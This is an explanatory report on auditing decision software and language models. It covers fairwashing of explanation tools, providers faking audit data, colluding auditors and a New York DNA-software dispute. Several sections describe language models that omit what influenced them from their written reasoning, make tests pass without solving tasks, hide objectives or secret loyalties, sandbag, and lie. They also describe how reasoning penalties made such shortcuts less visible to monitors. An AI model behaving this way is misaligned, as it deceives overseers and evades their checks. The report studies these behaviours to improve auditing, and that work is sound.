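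The same experiments show that the tools can be accurate when nobody is trying to fool them. Before the attack, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 for one defendant and every other feature a weight of zero, which was correct. Race also remained the top-ranked feature when the provider's detector was too inaccurate to tell copies from real cases. But these models used a single feature, the easiest possible test, so the result does not establish that LIME or SHAP would rank 20 interacting features correctly for an honest lender.

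Later tools have done better against this attack. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the hidden bias more often. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports that its new explanation method was not misled. Neither result rules out deception by a provider that knows which tool the regulator will use. Slack and colleagues found that systems built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so a new tool may resist an old attack only because nobody has yet designed an attack against it. An auditor with the code could look for the step that separates real cases from artificial ones, much as an examiner could have looked for Volkswagen's test mode.

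### Choosing the data the auditor sees

A provider can also leave its model and explanations unchanged and choose which cases the auditor examines. Suppose a lender accepts 50% of men and 30% of women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.6, below the 0.8 minimum of the 80 percent rule. If the lender hands over a sample of genuine records with somewhat more accepted women and refused men, the rates in the sample might be 45% for men and 36% for women, which gives a ratio of 0.8.

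In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) studied how much fairer a dishonest provider could make its data sample look before a supervisor noticed. The supervisor, who can obtain the full dataset, draws many random samples of the same size as the provider's and measures how far each one differs from the full data. It rejects the provider's sample if it differs more than 95% of the random ones do. The researchers used seven statistical tests, most of them of this kind, because each measures a different sort of difference. The provider knew the tests in advance, generated 100 samples at each target level of fairness, and submitted the fairest-looking one that passed them all.

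| Decision data | True ratio | Best undetected ratio, 10% sample | Best undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | None above the true ratio |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

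The provider could reach 0.8 on three of the seven datasets. Two of those started close to 0.8. The third, on bank fraud, started far below it, but only about 1% of its cases had the relevant outcome. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 such cases, so replacing a few changed the ratio greatly. The tests kept the provider below 0.8 on the other four datasets, and doubling the sample restricted the provider further on all seven. The tests most easily caught techniques that invented or altered individual records, but often missed those that only reselected or swapped real people.

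Using seven tests together also raises the risk of accusing an honest provider. If the tests were independent and each wrongly rejected 5% of honest samples, at least one would reject an honest sample 30% of the time. The tests overlap, so the true rate is probably lower, but a supervisor would need to know it before alleging fraud.

In the same set-up, a supervisor who holds the full dataset can simply calculate the ratio from it instead of using the sample. The tests are then mainly useful for showing that the provider tried to mislead the auditor. Lafargue and colleagues therefore advise auditors not to let the provider choose the sample. But the full dataset also comes from the provider, and these tests would not reveal whether someone had edited it beforehand.

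### Using what the auditor already knows

An auditor who sends queries can avoid the provider's data, but the provider may falsify its answers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, asked whether the auditor could catch this by including cases with known correct answers. For example, an auditor of a content filter might include posts that any reasonable filter would allow. If the provider changes many answers to look fair, it should start getting these cases wrong.

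The method fails if the provider knows the auditor's cases and answers, because the provider can then work out and submit a set of replies that is both fair and accurate enough to seem honest. The method assumes that at least one such set exists, since otherwise the auditor could condemn the provider without asking anything. A public benchmark is useless for this purpose, however large it is, because the provider can see it too.

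If the auditor keeps the cases private, the provider's best strategy is to change as few answers as possible. The auditor's chance of detecting the manipulation depends on two distances, τ and δ. The tolerance, τ, is how far the provider's answers may stray from the known ones before the auditor calls them dishonest, and δ is how far the known answers are from the nearest perfectly fair set. The auditor cannot detect the manipulation if the known answers are perfectly fair, which makes δ zero, and is certain to detect it if δ equals τ.

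For values in between, the paper's formula contains an error. With three cases and δ at half of τ, it gives a probability of 125%. Reversing the sign of the last term gives 12.5%, which agrees with the geometry of a sphere cut by a plane. Under the corrected formula, with δ at a tenth of τ, the auditor catches the provider about 20% of the time with 100 cases and 98% with 1,000. These figures are based on the assumption that all honest models within the tolerance are equally likely, which is convenient for the proof but unlikely to be true of trained models.

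The experiments were less encouraging than that calculation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained models to predict employment in Minnesota and to recognise attributes in photographs of celebrities. They then adapted four standard methods for repairing unfair models to fake fair answers. Providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. As the number of queries rose to 5,000, the gap they could hide fell to zero in only one of the four tasks shown, recognising a smile.

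Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models agree closely with the known answers and the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. On harder tasks, honest models make more errors, so the limit has to be looser and a provider has more room to lie. Suppose honest models get up to 15% of cases wrong and a provider's own model gets 12% wrong. In an audit of 500 men and 500 women, the provider can add 30 errors and stay within the limit. If all 30 change refusals of women into acceptances, the women's acceptance rate rises by 6 percentage points.

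Lending is likely to be one of the harder tasks because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. The auditor therefore has no correct answers for rejected applicants, who are the people who complain.

### Auditors who work for the provider

All these methods assume an honest auditor. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) considered what happens when several organisations audit a language model together and some of them secretly help its provider. Hospitals or employers might want to pool results because each has too few cases. They cannot share patient records or job applications, so they instead report how many cases from each group they tested and how many got a positive decision.

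A colluding auditor can easily invent counts. Suppose honest auditors find that a content filter flags 100 of 1,000 comments about Christians and 330 of 1,000 about Muslims, a gap of 23 points. If the colluding auditor then reports another 1,000 harmless comments about Muslims, none of them flagged, the rate for Muslims drops to 16.5% and the gap to 6.5 points. In an experiment with 20 honest auditors and a real gap of about 23 points, two colluding auditors were enough to make the model pass as fair.

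Auditopus, the system that Biswas and colleagues propose, addresses this by comparing each auditor's reports with its own earlier ones. Discarding unusual reports would also exclude honest auditors that serve unusual populations. The audit runs in rounds with a fixed number of queries, so no auditor can dominate the total with one very large report. An honest auditor's results stay fairly stable because it keeps drawing from the same cases. If a colluding auditor keeps adjusting its numbers to cancel out the others, its results become inconsistent, and the honest auditors give its reports less weight.

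This reduced the average error in the estimated gap by up to 78% compared with no defence. Even when 49% of the auditors were colluding, no moderately or very unfair model passed as fair. Models close to the limit were harder to judge, because a small shift could change the verdict. The design also assumes that the colluding auditors do not coordinate, although a provider that recruited several would have good reason to coordinate them. Because the defence looks for inconsistency, an auditor that told the same small lie in every round should be harder to catch than one whose lies varied.

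### How often real providers deceive

The fairwashing experiments measure what a dishonest provider could achieve. The researchers built the dishonest provider themselves, so a 100% success rate on COMPAS data shows that an attack works, but not how many companies use it.

Estimating the true rate would require a random sample of providers and a way to learn the real reasons for their decisions and what their staff intended. None of these experiments had that. The Facebook study came closest because it checked a real company's explanations against known facts, but it covered only one company and found misleading statements without evidence of intent.

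Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention two incidents in which Meta gave researchers an inaccurate picture. In one, scientists found inconsistencies in data that the company had supplied to them. In the other, researchers found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently during a study of its effects than it had before. Neither account establishes deliberate deception. Known incidents also cannot show how often providers' explanations are false, because successful deceptions go undetected and nobody counts the true explanations.

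### Whether written reasoning mentions what mattered

A language model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer, even if the provider passes the reasoning on in good faith. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the file's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in five of the settings their reasoning mentioned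 the hint less than 2% of the time.

These omissions are serious for a person affected by a decision. An applicant could receive a page of sensible reasoning about her income when a remark in her file had decided the outcome. But both models are now old, and the percentages should not be applied to current ones. The test also covers only influences that the researchers planted, and the hints were easy to use. Copying an answer from metadata requires no working out, so a model can do it without writing about it.

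METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined that last point in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models clues that were so hard to decode that the models had to work them out in writing, and their written reasoning almost always showed that they were using the clue. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about long calculations than about a bias that acts in one step, such as a bias against a postcode.

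A model's written reasoning can also expose misconduct that the results alone would not. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the first model's actions, and 95% when it also read the reasoning. The first model often wrote openly about what it was going to do.

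### Training that changes what a model writes

That openness can decrease if developers punish a model for what it writes. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a good score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

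An auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, the run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. The 61% refers to vocabulary, not to the number of shortcuts admitted. At the end of training, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts the model took. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

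Some models can also adjust their reasoning without such an accident. The CoTControl benchmark measures how well a model can control what appears in its written reasoning. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a set of forum comments, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on it than any current model, and nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark did not exist yet. Reasoning that never mentions postcodes is therefore weak evidence that postcodes played no part in a loan assessment, although a model that can leave something out does not necessarily do so.

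An auditor who can run the lender's language model can adapt the hint test to check whether the postcode affected the decision. They would submit the applicant's file many times with her own address and many times with an address in an unflagged district, since a single pair of answers could differ by chance. If the model refuses less often with the second address, the postcode matters, and the auditor can count how often the reasoning for the refusals mentions it. The applicant cannot make that comparison because she has only one refusal and one page of reasoning.

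## Experiments that compare auditors with and without access to internals

An auditor can run that address test with queries alone, if the lender allows enough of them. To measure how much access to internals helps, researchers have given auditors the same task with different levels of access, using models whose true behaviour the researchers already knew.

### Trading access for data and computing power

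In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) jointly varied how much of the model an auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power the auditor had, to find out whether one of these resources can replace another. If an auditor with little access and many queries does as well as one with full access and few queries, a provider that refuses to show its model could offer more queries instead.

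The auditor in each experiment was a probe, which the researchers trained on cases with known answers and tested on new ones. They measured its computing power by its number of parameters. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's decision or reply. The next level added the score or word probabilities behind it. Further levels added hidden layers, the sets of values a network computes between input and output, starting with those nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination of resources 64 times. Their charts of trade-offs between resources use the best of the 64 runs, as measured on the test data, so an auditor with a single attempt should expect somewhat worse results.

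One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries to each classifier, along with the answers. More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10.

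Access to internals adds little here because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it. Suppose a lender accepts 50% of men and 30% of women. An auditor who tests the model on 50 men and 50 women will estimate the 20-point gap with a standard error of about 10 points. With 500 of each, the standard error falls to about 3 points.

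A larger probe helped partly because the set-up required it to learn from examples how to estimate a gap that a human auditor could find by subtraction. Separating access from queries is also artificial for an on-site audit, because an auditor who can run the model in the provider's offices can put as many cases through it as time allows.

For the other two tasks, Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a probe scores two lies at 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest replies at 0.6 and 0.1. The lie has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

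### Falsified answers and lies

In the test of falsified answers, a dishonest provider answers some queries with the model's real output for a similar case that received the opposite decision by a similar margin. For example, if a lender's threshold is 8 and the auditor asks about an applicant who scored 6, the lender might report the result of a similar applicant who scored 10.

A probe given only the decision had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries or parameters. On average, the score behind the decision added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06 and the hidden layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer between those two hidden layers added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it still carries details of the substituted case that later layers have lost. More queries helped up to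 about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

Access therefore mattered most in this task, but it raised the average AUROC only to about 0.69. The probe's task was also harder than a white-box auditor's would be, because the probe received the internal values that came with each answer but could not run the classifier. An auditor with the model could run the disputed case and see at once that the score was 6. The experiment is more informative about remote interfaces that pass on internal values than about on-site inspections.

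In the third task, the probe had to distinguish lies from honest replies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and misjudged a statement that it judged correctly without those instructions. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

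With 3,000 labelled transcripts and no hidden layers, the average AUROC was 0.90. It was 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the hidden layer nearest the output, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Access to one layer could therefore save an auditor from labelling thousands of transcripts. The benefit varied between models. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies the probe could already detect fairly well from the text.

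Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 can raise many false alarms when lies are rare. At one plausible threshold, it would catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 100 is a lie, about 85% of the flagged replies would be honest.

More seriously, the probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. Probes with access to all layers and 3,000 training transcripts averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on lies told under instruction, but 0.67 on new kinds, such as denying knowledge of a subject to a user who has announced a harmful purpose. In another new kind, a model facing a harmful request picked an answer it would not normally give, and the probes for two of the models performed at chance (0.49 and 0.47). Training on more transcripts usually made the probes that saw hidden layers slightly worse on new kinds of lie.

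Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly learned to detect the instruction to lie, which may leave traces in the internal values. If so, hidden layers outperformed text partly because they made the instruction easier to detect. An auditor who trained a probe on lies told on instruction would then have little reason to trust it on a lender's model that gives false reasons without being instructed to.

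### Bias that a standard test missed

A standard black-box test for bias changes a word such as "male" to "female" and compares the outputs. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) instead used steering vectors to change the concept inside the model. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal values that corresponds to a concept such as gender. They found it by running the model on sentences with masculine, feminine or neutral associations and comparing the internal values, giving most weight to the sentences that the model linked most strongly to one gender.

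They then gave the model 1,000 loan applications from the corrected German credit data, with the gender marked as unknown. At one layer they replaced the internal values h with

h′ = h − (the part of h along the gender direction) + λv,

where v is the steering vector. The subtraction removes any gender that the model has inferred from the rest of the application. The researchers moved λ in steps of 0.2 from −1, the masculine end, to 1, the feminine end, and recorded how the predicted probability of bad credit changed. The slope of that change measures the model's sensitivity to gender.

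The table compares this slope with two black-box tests, in percentage points. A negative number means the model was less likely to rate women as bad risks.

| Model | Gender stated in the application | Strongly gendered first names | Steering, with two different vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 and −4.82 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 and −0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 and −1.78 |
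| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 and −2.15 |

For Llama 3.1, stating the gender changed the result by less than one point, while steering gave a slope of about five. Cyberey and colleagues then tested whether the model would treat realistic applications differently by replacing the stated gender with first names. Names used almost exclusively by one sex produced a difference of 4.26 points, close to the result from steering. The white-box audit had therefore pointed to a real bias that the standard test missed, but a better black-box test could also find it.

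This confirmation depends heavily on the choice of names. When the researchers also included names with up to 10% of bearers from the other sex, the difference for Llama 3.1 fell to 1.26 points. Names used by only one sex may carry other signals, such as ethnic origin. Steering had less effect than adding names on how the model used the rest of the application. It changed the measured importance of inputs such as credit history and savings by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with up to 0.07 for adding names.

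The evidence is weaker for a second task, in which models had to convict or acquit a defendant based on a single quoted remark. The black-box test compared remarks in African American Language with equivalents in White Mainstream English. Saul-7B, a model specialised in legal texts, convicted 2.91 points more often for the African American versions. Steering it towards a black racial identity gave a slope of 19.66, but a second steering vector, made from other texts, gave a slope of only 4.62. When the researchers stated the defendant's race outright, the model convicted defendants described as black 14.70 points less often than those described as white.

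Cyberey and colleagues stress that their two vectors at least agreed on the direction of the bias, while the black-box tests contradicted each other. That is a fair point about how fragile prompts are. However, steering can push internal values into positions that no real case would produce, and the slope depends on how the researchers scale the vector. The slope shows that race can affect the model's output, but not how large the effect is in real cases. An auditor who finds such a slope in a lender's model still needs to test realistic applications before accusing the lender.

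### Planted flaws in clinical models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted the flaws themselves, so they could check every finding. This wasn't possible in credit scoring, where nobody knew the right amount of bias in advance. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict patients' outcomes after six months, then made 24 copies with one flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients. Others reversed the effect of an established risk factor or contained an implausible jump in risk, for example at a certain age. Most of the flaws were large, and a typical one would lower a predicted 50% risk of death to 27%.

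The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could query each model and run its own calculations, but it had no access to the internals and did not know which models had a planted flaw. It audited each model three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits, with a median of 12 tool calls per audit. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 flaws.

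The language model also reported many minor or unfounded problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of these described a real but small problem, but for 15% of all the reports they checked, they could not find the problem in the audited model. The language model listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of models without a planted flaw. Somebody would have to sort through such lists, although the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful audits. The task was also easier than a real audit because the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for.

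Liu and Yang's white-box condition was too limited to show whether access to internals helps auditors find flaws. They gave the auditor the weights of only two networks, neither with a planted flaw, and tested how well it could imitate them with a formula. The weights made little difference to the formulas, which accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs when the auditor had the weights and 94.7% when it could only query the networks.

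*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) had made the direct comparison on a small scale earlier the same month. Liu and Yang trained a network with 209 weights on simulated patient records that omitted many deaths among female farmers over 65, so the network underestimated that group's risk. Given a calculator, GPT-6 Astra found the group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. On a network without the bias, it raised one false alarm in three runs with the weights and none without them.

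When Liu and Yang took the calculator away and printed the weights in the prompt, the auditor declined the task in all three runs. With more detailed instructions, it found the group in two of three runs. They concluded that computation mattered and access to the weights did not. The result is convincing for a network with 11 inputs and an interface that returns genuine answers to unlimited queries. Liu and Yang mention a contrary result from Nusrat and Nusrat's study of small networks for planning radiotherapy, in which a language model with few queries and no calculator did worse than one that read the weights. Access to internals may therefore be more valuable when a provider limits queries.

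An auditor cannot tell from queries or weights whether a pattern in a model is true of the world. In the stroke study, the auditor listed 601 relationships in the clean models that went beyond established medical knowledge. Only 11% held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

The clinical auditor knew roughly what kinds of flaw to expect, but an auditor of a language model may have to find a behaviour that nobody has described to them and that the model's answers deny.

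In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with the hidden objective of exploiting weaknesses in the system that scored its answers. Three teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries did not. This is the clearest success for deeper access, but it does not separate the value of the weights from that of the data. Only one team was restricted to queries, so the difference could also have come from the people involved.

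Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested models that held one of three kinds of secret: a word, a coded instruction or the user's gender. Each model acted on its secret but denied knowing it. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret using black-box or white-box tools.

The most effective tool was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A related method makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. Both are black-box methods because they use only text, but the second requires more control than an ordinary chat service allows.

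The white-box tools included the logit lens, which translates values from the middle of the network into words, and sparse autoencoders, which break those values down into features that people can label. These tools generally worked better than reading the conversation alone, but not as well as prefilling. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in its internal values. No method worked well on direct questions about the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues had reported much better white-box results for the word in an earlier draft, but traced them to an artefact of how they had prepared the models.

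### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues made a much broader comparison, which is the strongest evidence against assuming that deeper access produces better audits. They used 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The investigator, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one additional tool. It made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 set-ups. In each attempt it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

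| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a prompt generator | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a prompt generator | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a prompt generator | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a prompt generator | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

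In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. The prompt generator was another language model that wrote many varied inputs for the tool and returned all the results to the investigator.

The models fell into four groups, each trained differently. On average, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the group that was easiest to audit. They made little difference in another group and lowered the rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points in the other two, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Steering towards honesty did the most harm, because models steered this way often confessed to faults they did not have and the investigator followed these false leads.

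White-box tools helped with some behaviours. When one model was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with sparse autoencoders, and 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal values in words. But it succeeded in 15 with either text completion or prefilling, each combined with a prompt generator. For a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, none of the white-box tools helped. When the investigator made that model write users' messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how it treated people from different companies.

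AuditBench is weaker evidence that internals are useless. Adding a prompt generator to the black-box tools raised their success by about 17 to 23 points without changing their access, so the design of a tool mattered more than its access to internals. Three of the five white-box tools examined the model's internal values on 50 generic prompts, which may never trigger a behaviour confined to particular topics.

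The investigator also failed to follow up on some good leads. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. Sparse autoencoders revealed features related to the format of programming-competition problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The investigator was Haiku 4.5, a small model that is no longer recent, and a stronger one might have made the connection. Human experts might have too, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not test any.

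Access to internals also had mixed effects in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Auditors had to judge whether each of five models was hiding its abilities. They classified only one correctly, and two once they could train the models. Their white-box tools produced both useful evidence and false alarms.

### A behaviour that queries could not find

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied models that encouraged users with extreme views to take harmful action if it would benefit one particular politician, but otherwise behaved normally. They tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions and prefilling, making 30 attempts with each technique on each model. No attempt exposed the loyalty when the auditors did not know the politician, even if they knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. When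 they did know the politician, the highest success rate for any technique was 17%, and many techniques still found nothing.

An auditor could try one politician after another, but testing 100 politicians with 50 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each combination would require 100,000 conversations. The auditor would also have to compare the results with those for other politicians, because ordinary models sometimes give similar answers to extreme prompts.

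Checking the training data was far more effective. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate 100 random training conversations by how concerning they were. When one in eight training conversations promoted the loyalty, five of the seven with the highest rating promoted it. When the share was one in 32, one of the three with the highest rating promoted it. A single such conversation could be enough to start an investigation, and the auditors would learn the politician's name from it. But if only one conversation in 1,000 promoted the loyalty, a random sample of 100 would contain none about 90% of the time.

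Lamerton and Roger did not test any white-box tools. They suggest that probes might succeed where the black-box techniques failed, but their results do not show whether an auditor with the weights but no training data would have found the loyalty.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the auditors were looking for. A fairness gap or an underestimated group of patients shows up as differences in a model's outputs, so an auditor with enough queries can find it without internals. Whether an answer belongs to the case in question, or whether a reply is a lie, depends on how the model produced it. A model can produce identical answers in different ways, which explains why access to hidden layers helped most in those tests. When a behaviour appears only in rare situations, the auditor first has to think of the right situation, and internals help only if they point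 towards it.

Tool quality also affects the results, and several studies compare a strong tool for one level of access with a weaker tool for the other. Steering revealed more credit bias in Llama 3.1 than a test that stated the applicant's gender, but a test that used first names revealed nearly as much. In AuditBench, black-box tools had the advantage because a language model wrote prompts for the most successful ones. These results partly reflect how much work the researchers put into each tool, so they don't show which level of access is better in general.

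Access to training data may explain why deeper access seemed much more useful to the teams in the study by Marks and colleagues than in AuditBench, where the investigator had no training data. The best black-box tools in AuditBench may have compensated by drawing out traces of that data. Text completion succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, perhaps because raw text resembled those documents. An auditor who negotiates for a language model's weights but not its training data may therefore give up the more useful of the two.

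The black-box auditors in these experiments received the model's genuine outputs, except in the test of falsified answers. A lender under investigation might alter the outputs. An auditor who runs the model on site does not depend on the lender's answers, but the comparisons that used genuine outputs do not measure this advantage. The table lists the main comparisons, including the loyalty study, which compared black-box techniques with a check of the training data.

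| Study | Task | Access compared | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Estimate a fairness gap | Decisions, scores, hidden layers | Access cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03 | Small classifiers and artificial data |
| Goyal and colleagues | Detect falsified answers | Decisions, scores, hidden layers | Chance with decisions alone; hidden layers helped | The probe could not run the model |
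| Goyal and colleagues | Detect lies by language models | Text, word probabilities, hidden layers | 0.92 with one layer and 100 transcripts; 0.90 with no layers and 3,000 | Fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lie |
| Cyberey and colleagues | Detect gender and racial bias | Changed inputs, changed internal values | Steering found bias that standard tests missed | First names also revealed the credit bias; racial results conflicted |
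| Liu and Yang | Find planted flaws in stroke models | Queries; weights for two clean networks | Queries found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits | No test of whether weights help to find flaws |
| Liu and Yang | Find a group with underestimated risk | Queries, weights | Three of three runs with either | One tiny network and simulated patients |
| Marks and colleagues | Find a hidden objective | Queries; weights with training data | The team with only queries failed | Four teams; weights and data not separated |
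| Cywiński and colleagues | Guess a model's secret | Text-based tools, internal values | Prefilling passed 90% on two of three secrets; white-box tools helped less | Simple secrets and a small auditor |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Find one of 14 hidden behaviours | Text-based tools, internal values | Up to 58.0% with black-box tools; white-box tools gave little or no gain overall | A weak investigator and tools of unequal quality |
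| Lamerton and Roger | Find a secret loyalty | Queries, training data | Queries found nothing until auditors knew the politician; data checks flagged examples | No white-box tools and small samples |

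## Cases in which outsiders inspected decision software

Unlike the researchers who planted flaws in models, outsiders who inspect software in real use don't know in advance what they should find, and they often have to fight for access. Criminal courts have produced the most detailed records of these disputes, because defendants have good reason to look for faults and judges explain in writing why they grant or refuse access.

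### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in 2010 to interpret samples containing several people's DNA. FST calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed DNA is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if a stranger did. A ratio above 1 supports the view that the suspect contributed, and the lab called that support limited up to 10, moderate up to 100, strong up to 1,000 and very strong above that. To get the overall ratio, FST multiplies together the ratios it calculates at 15 places in the genome, called loci.

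Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) report in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* that the lab refused for more than five years to let defence experts examine the DNA program FST, even in confidence. That changed with a gun possession case in which FST had linked the defendant to two guns, with ratios of 156 and 66 million. In July 2016, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, Judge Valerie Caproni found the code relevant to the case. Her protective order let defence experts read it but barred them from discussing it publicly.

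The experts found a function that contradicted the lab's sworn testimony and published papers. It removed a locus from the calculation whenever the genetic variants found there together made up at least 97% of all variants at that locus in any one of four reference populations. A match at such a locus proves little because almost anyone would match, but a suspect who has a variant missing from the sample has evidence in his favour there, and the function discarded it. Suppose two loci give likelihood ratios of 10 and 5, and a third gives 0.02. The product is 1, which is no evidence either way. Without the third locus, it is 50, which the lab would have called moderate support.

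The lab changed the program in 2011, soon after it began using FST in criminal cases. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, a technical leader at the lab later said staff had found a mathematical problem that could skew results. They recoded part of the program and ran a performance check, but did not repeat the full validation study or inform the state commission that oversees such methods. The lab's assistant director maintained that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program".

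Judge Valerie Caproni lifted the protective order in October 2017 at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica published the code. Matthews and colleagues then ran the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) with and without the function on 439 mixtures from the lab's own validation study. The function removed data from 104 of the mixtures (23.7%), which makes the lab's description of the change hard to defend.

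The harm to defendants is less clear. Matthews and colleagues made 28,000 comparisons between 40 of the affected mixtures and 700 people who had not contributed to them. They concluded from plots of the ratios that the function skewed results towards including innocent people. But their table of the lab's verbal labels contains 23 false inclusions with the function and 23 without it, because five new ones appeared and five old ones vanished. Some errors did become more serious, as the number of innocent people linked to a sample with at least moderate support rose from five to nine. Among all the labels that changed, however, 73 moved towards exclusion and 43 towards inclusion. The reviewers had found a real, undisclosed change, but these counts do not show that it incriminated many people.

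Defence lawyers writing in The Champion (2018) compared source code to the blueprints of a house and running the program to walking through the house. Both were necessary in New York, where the experts found the function by reading the code, but nobody could measure its effect without running the program on hundreds of samples.

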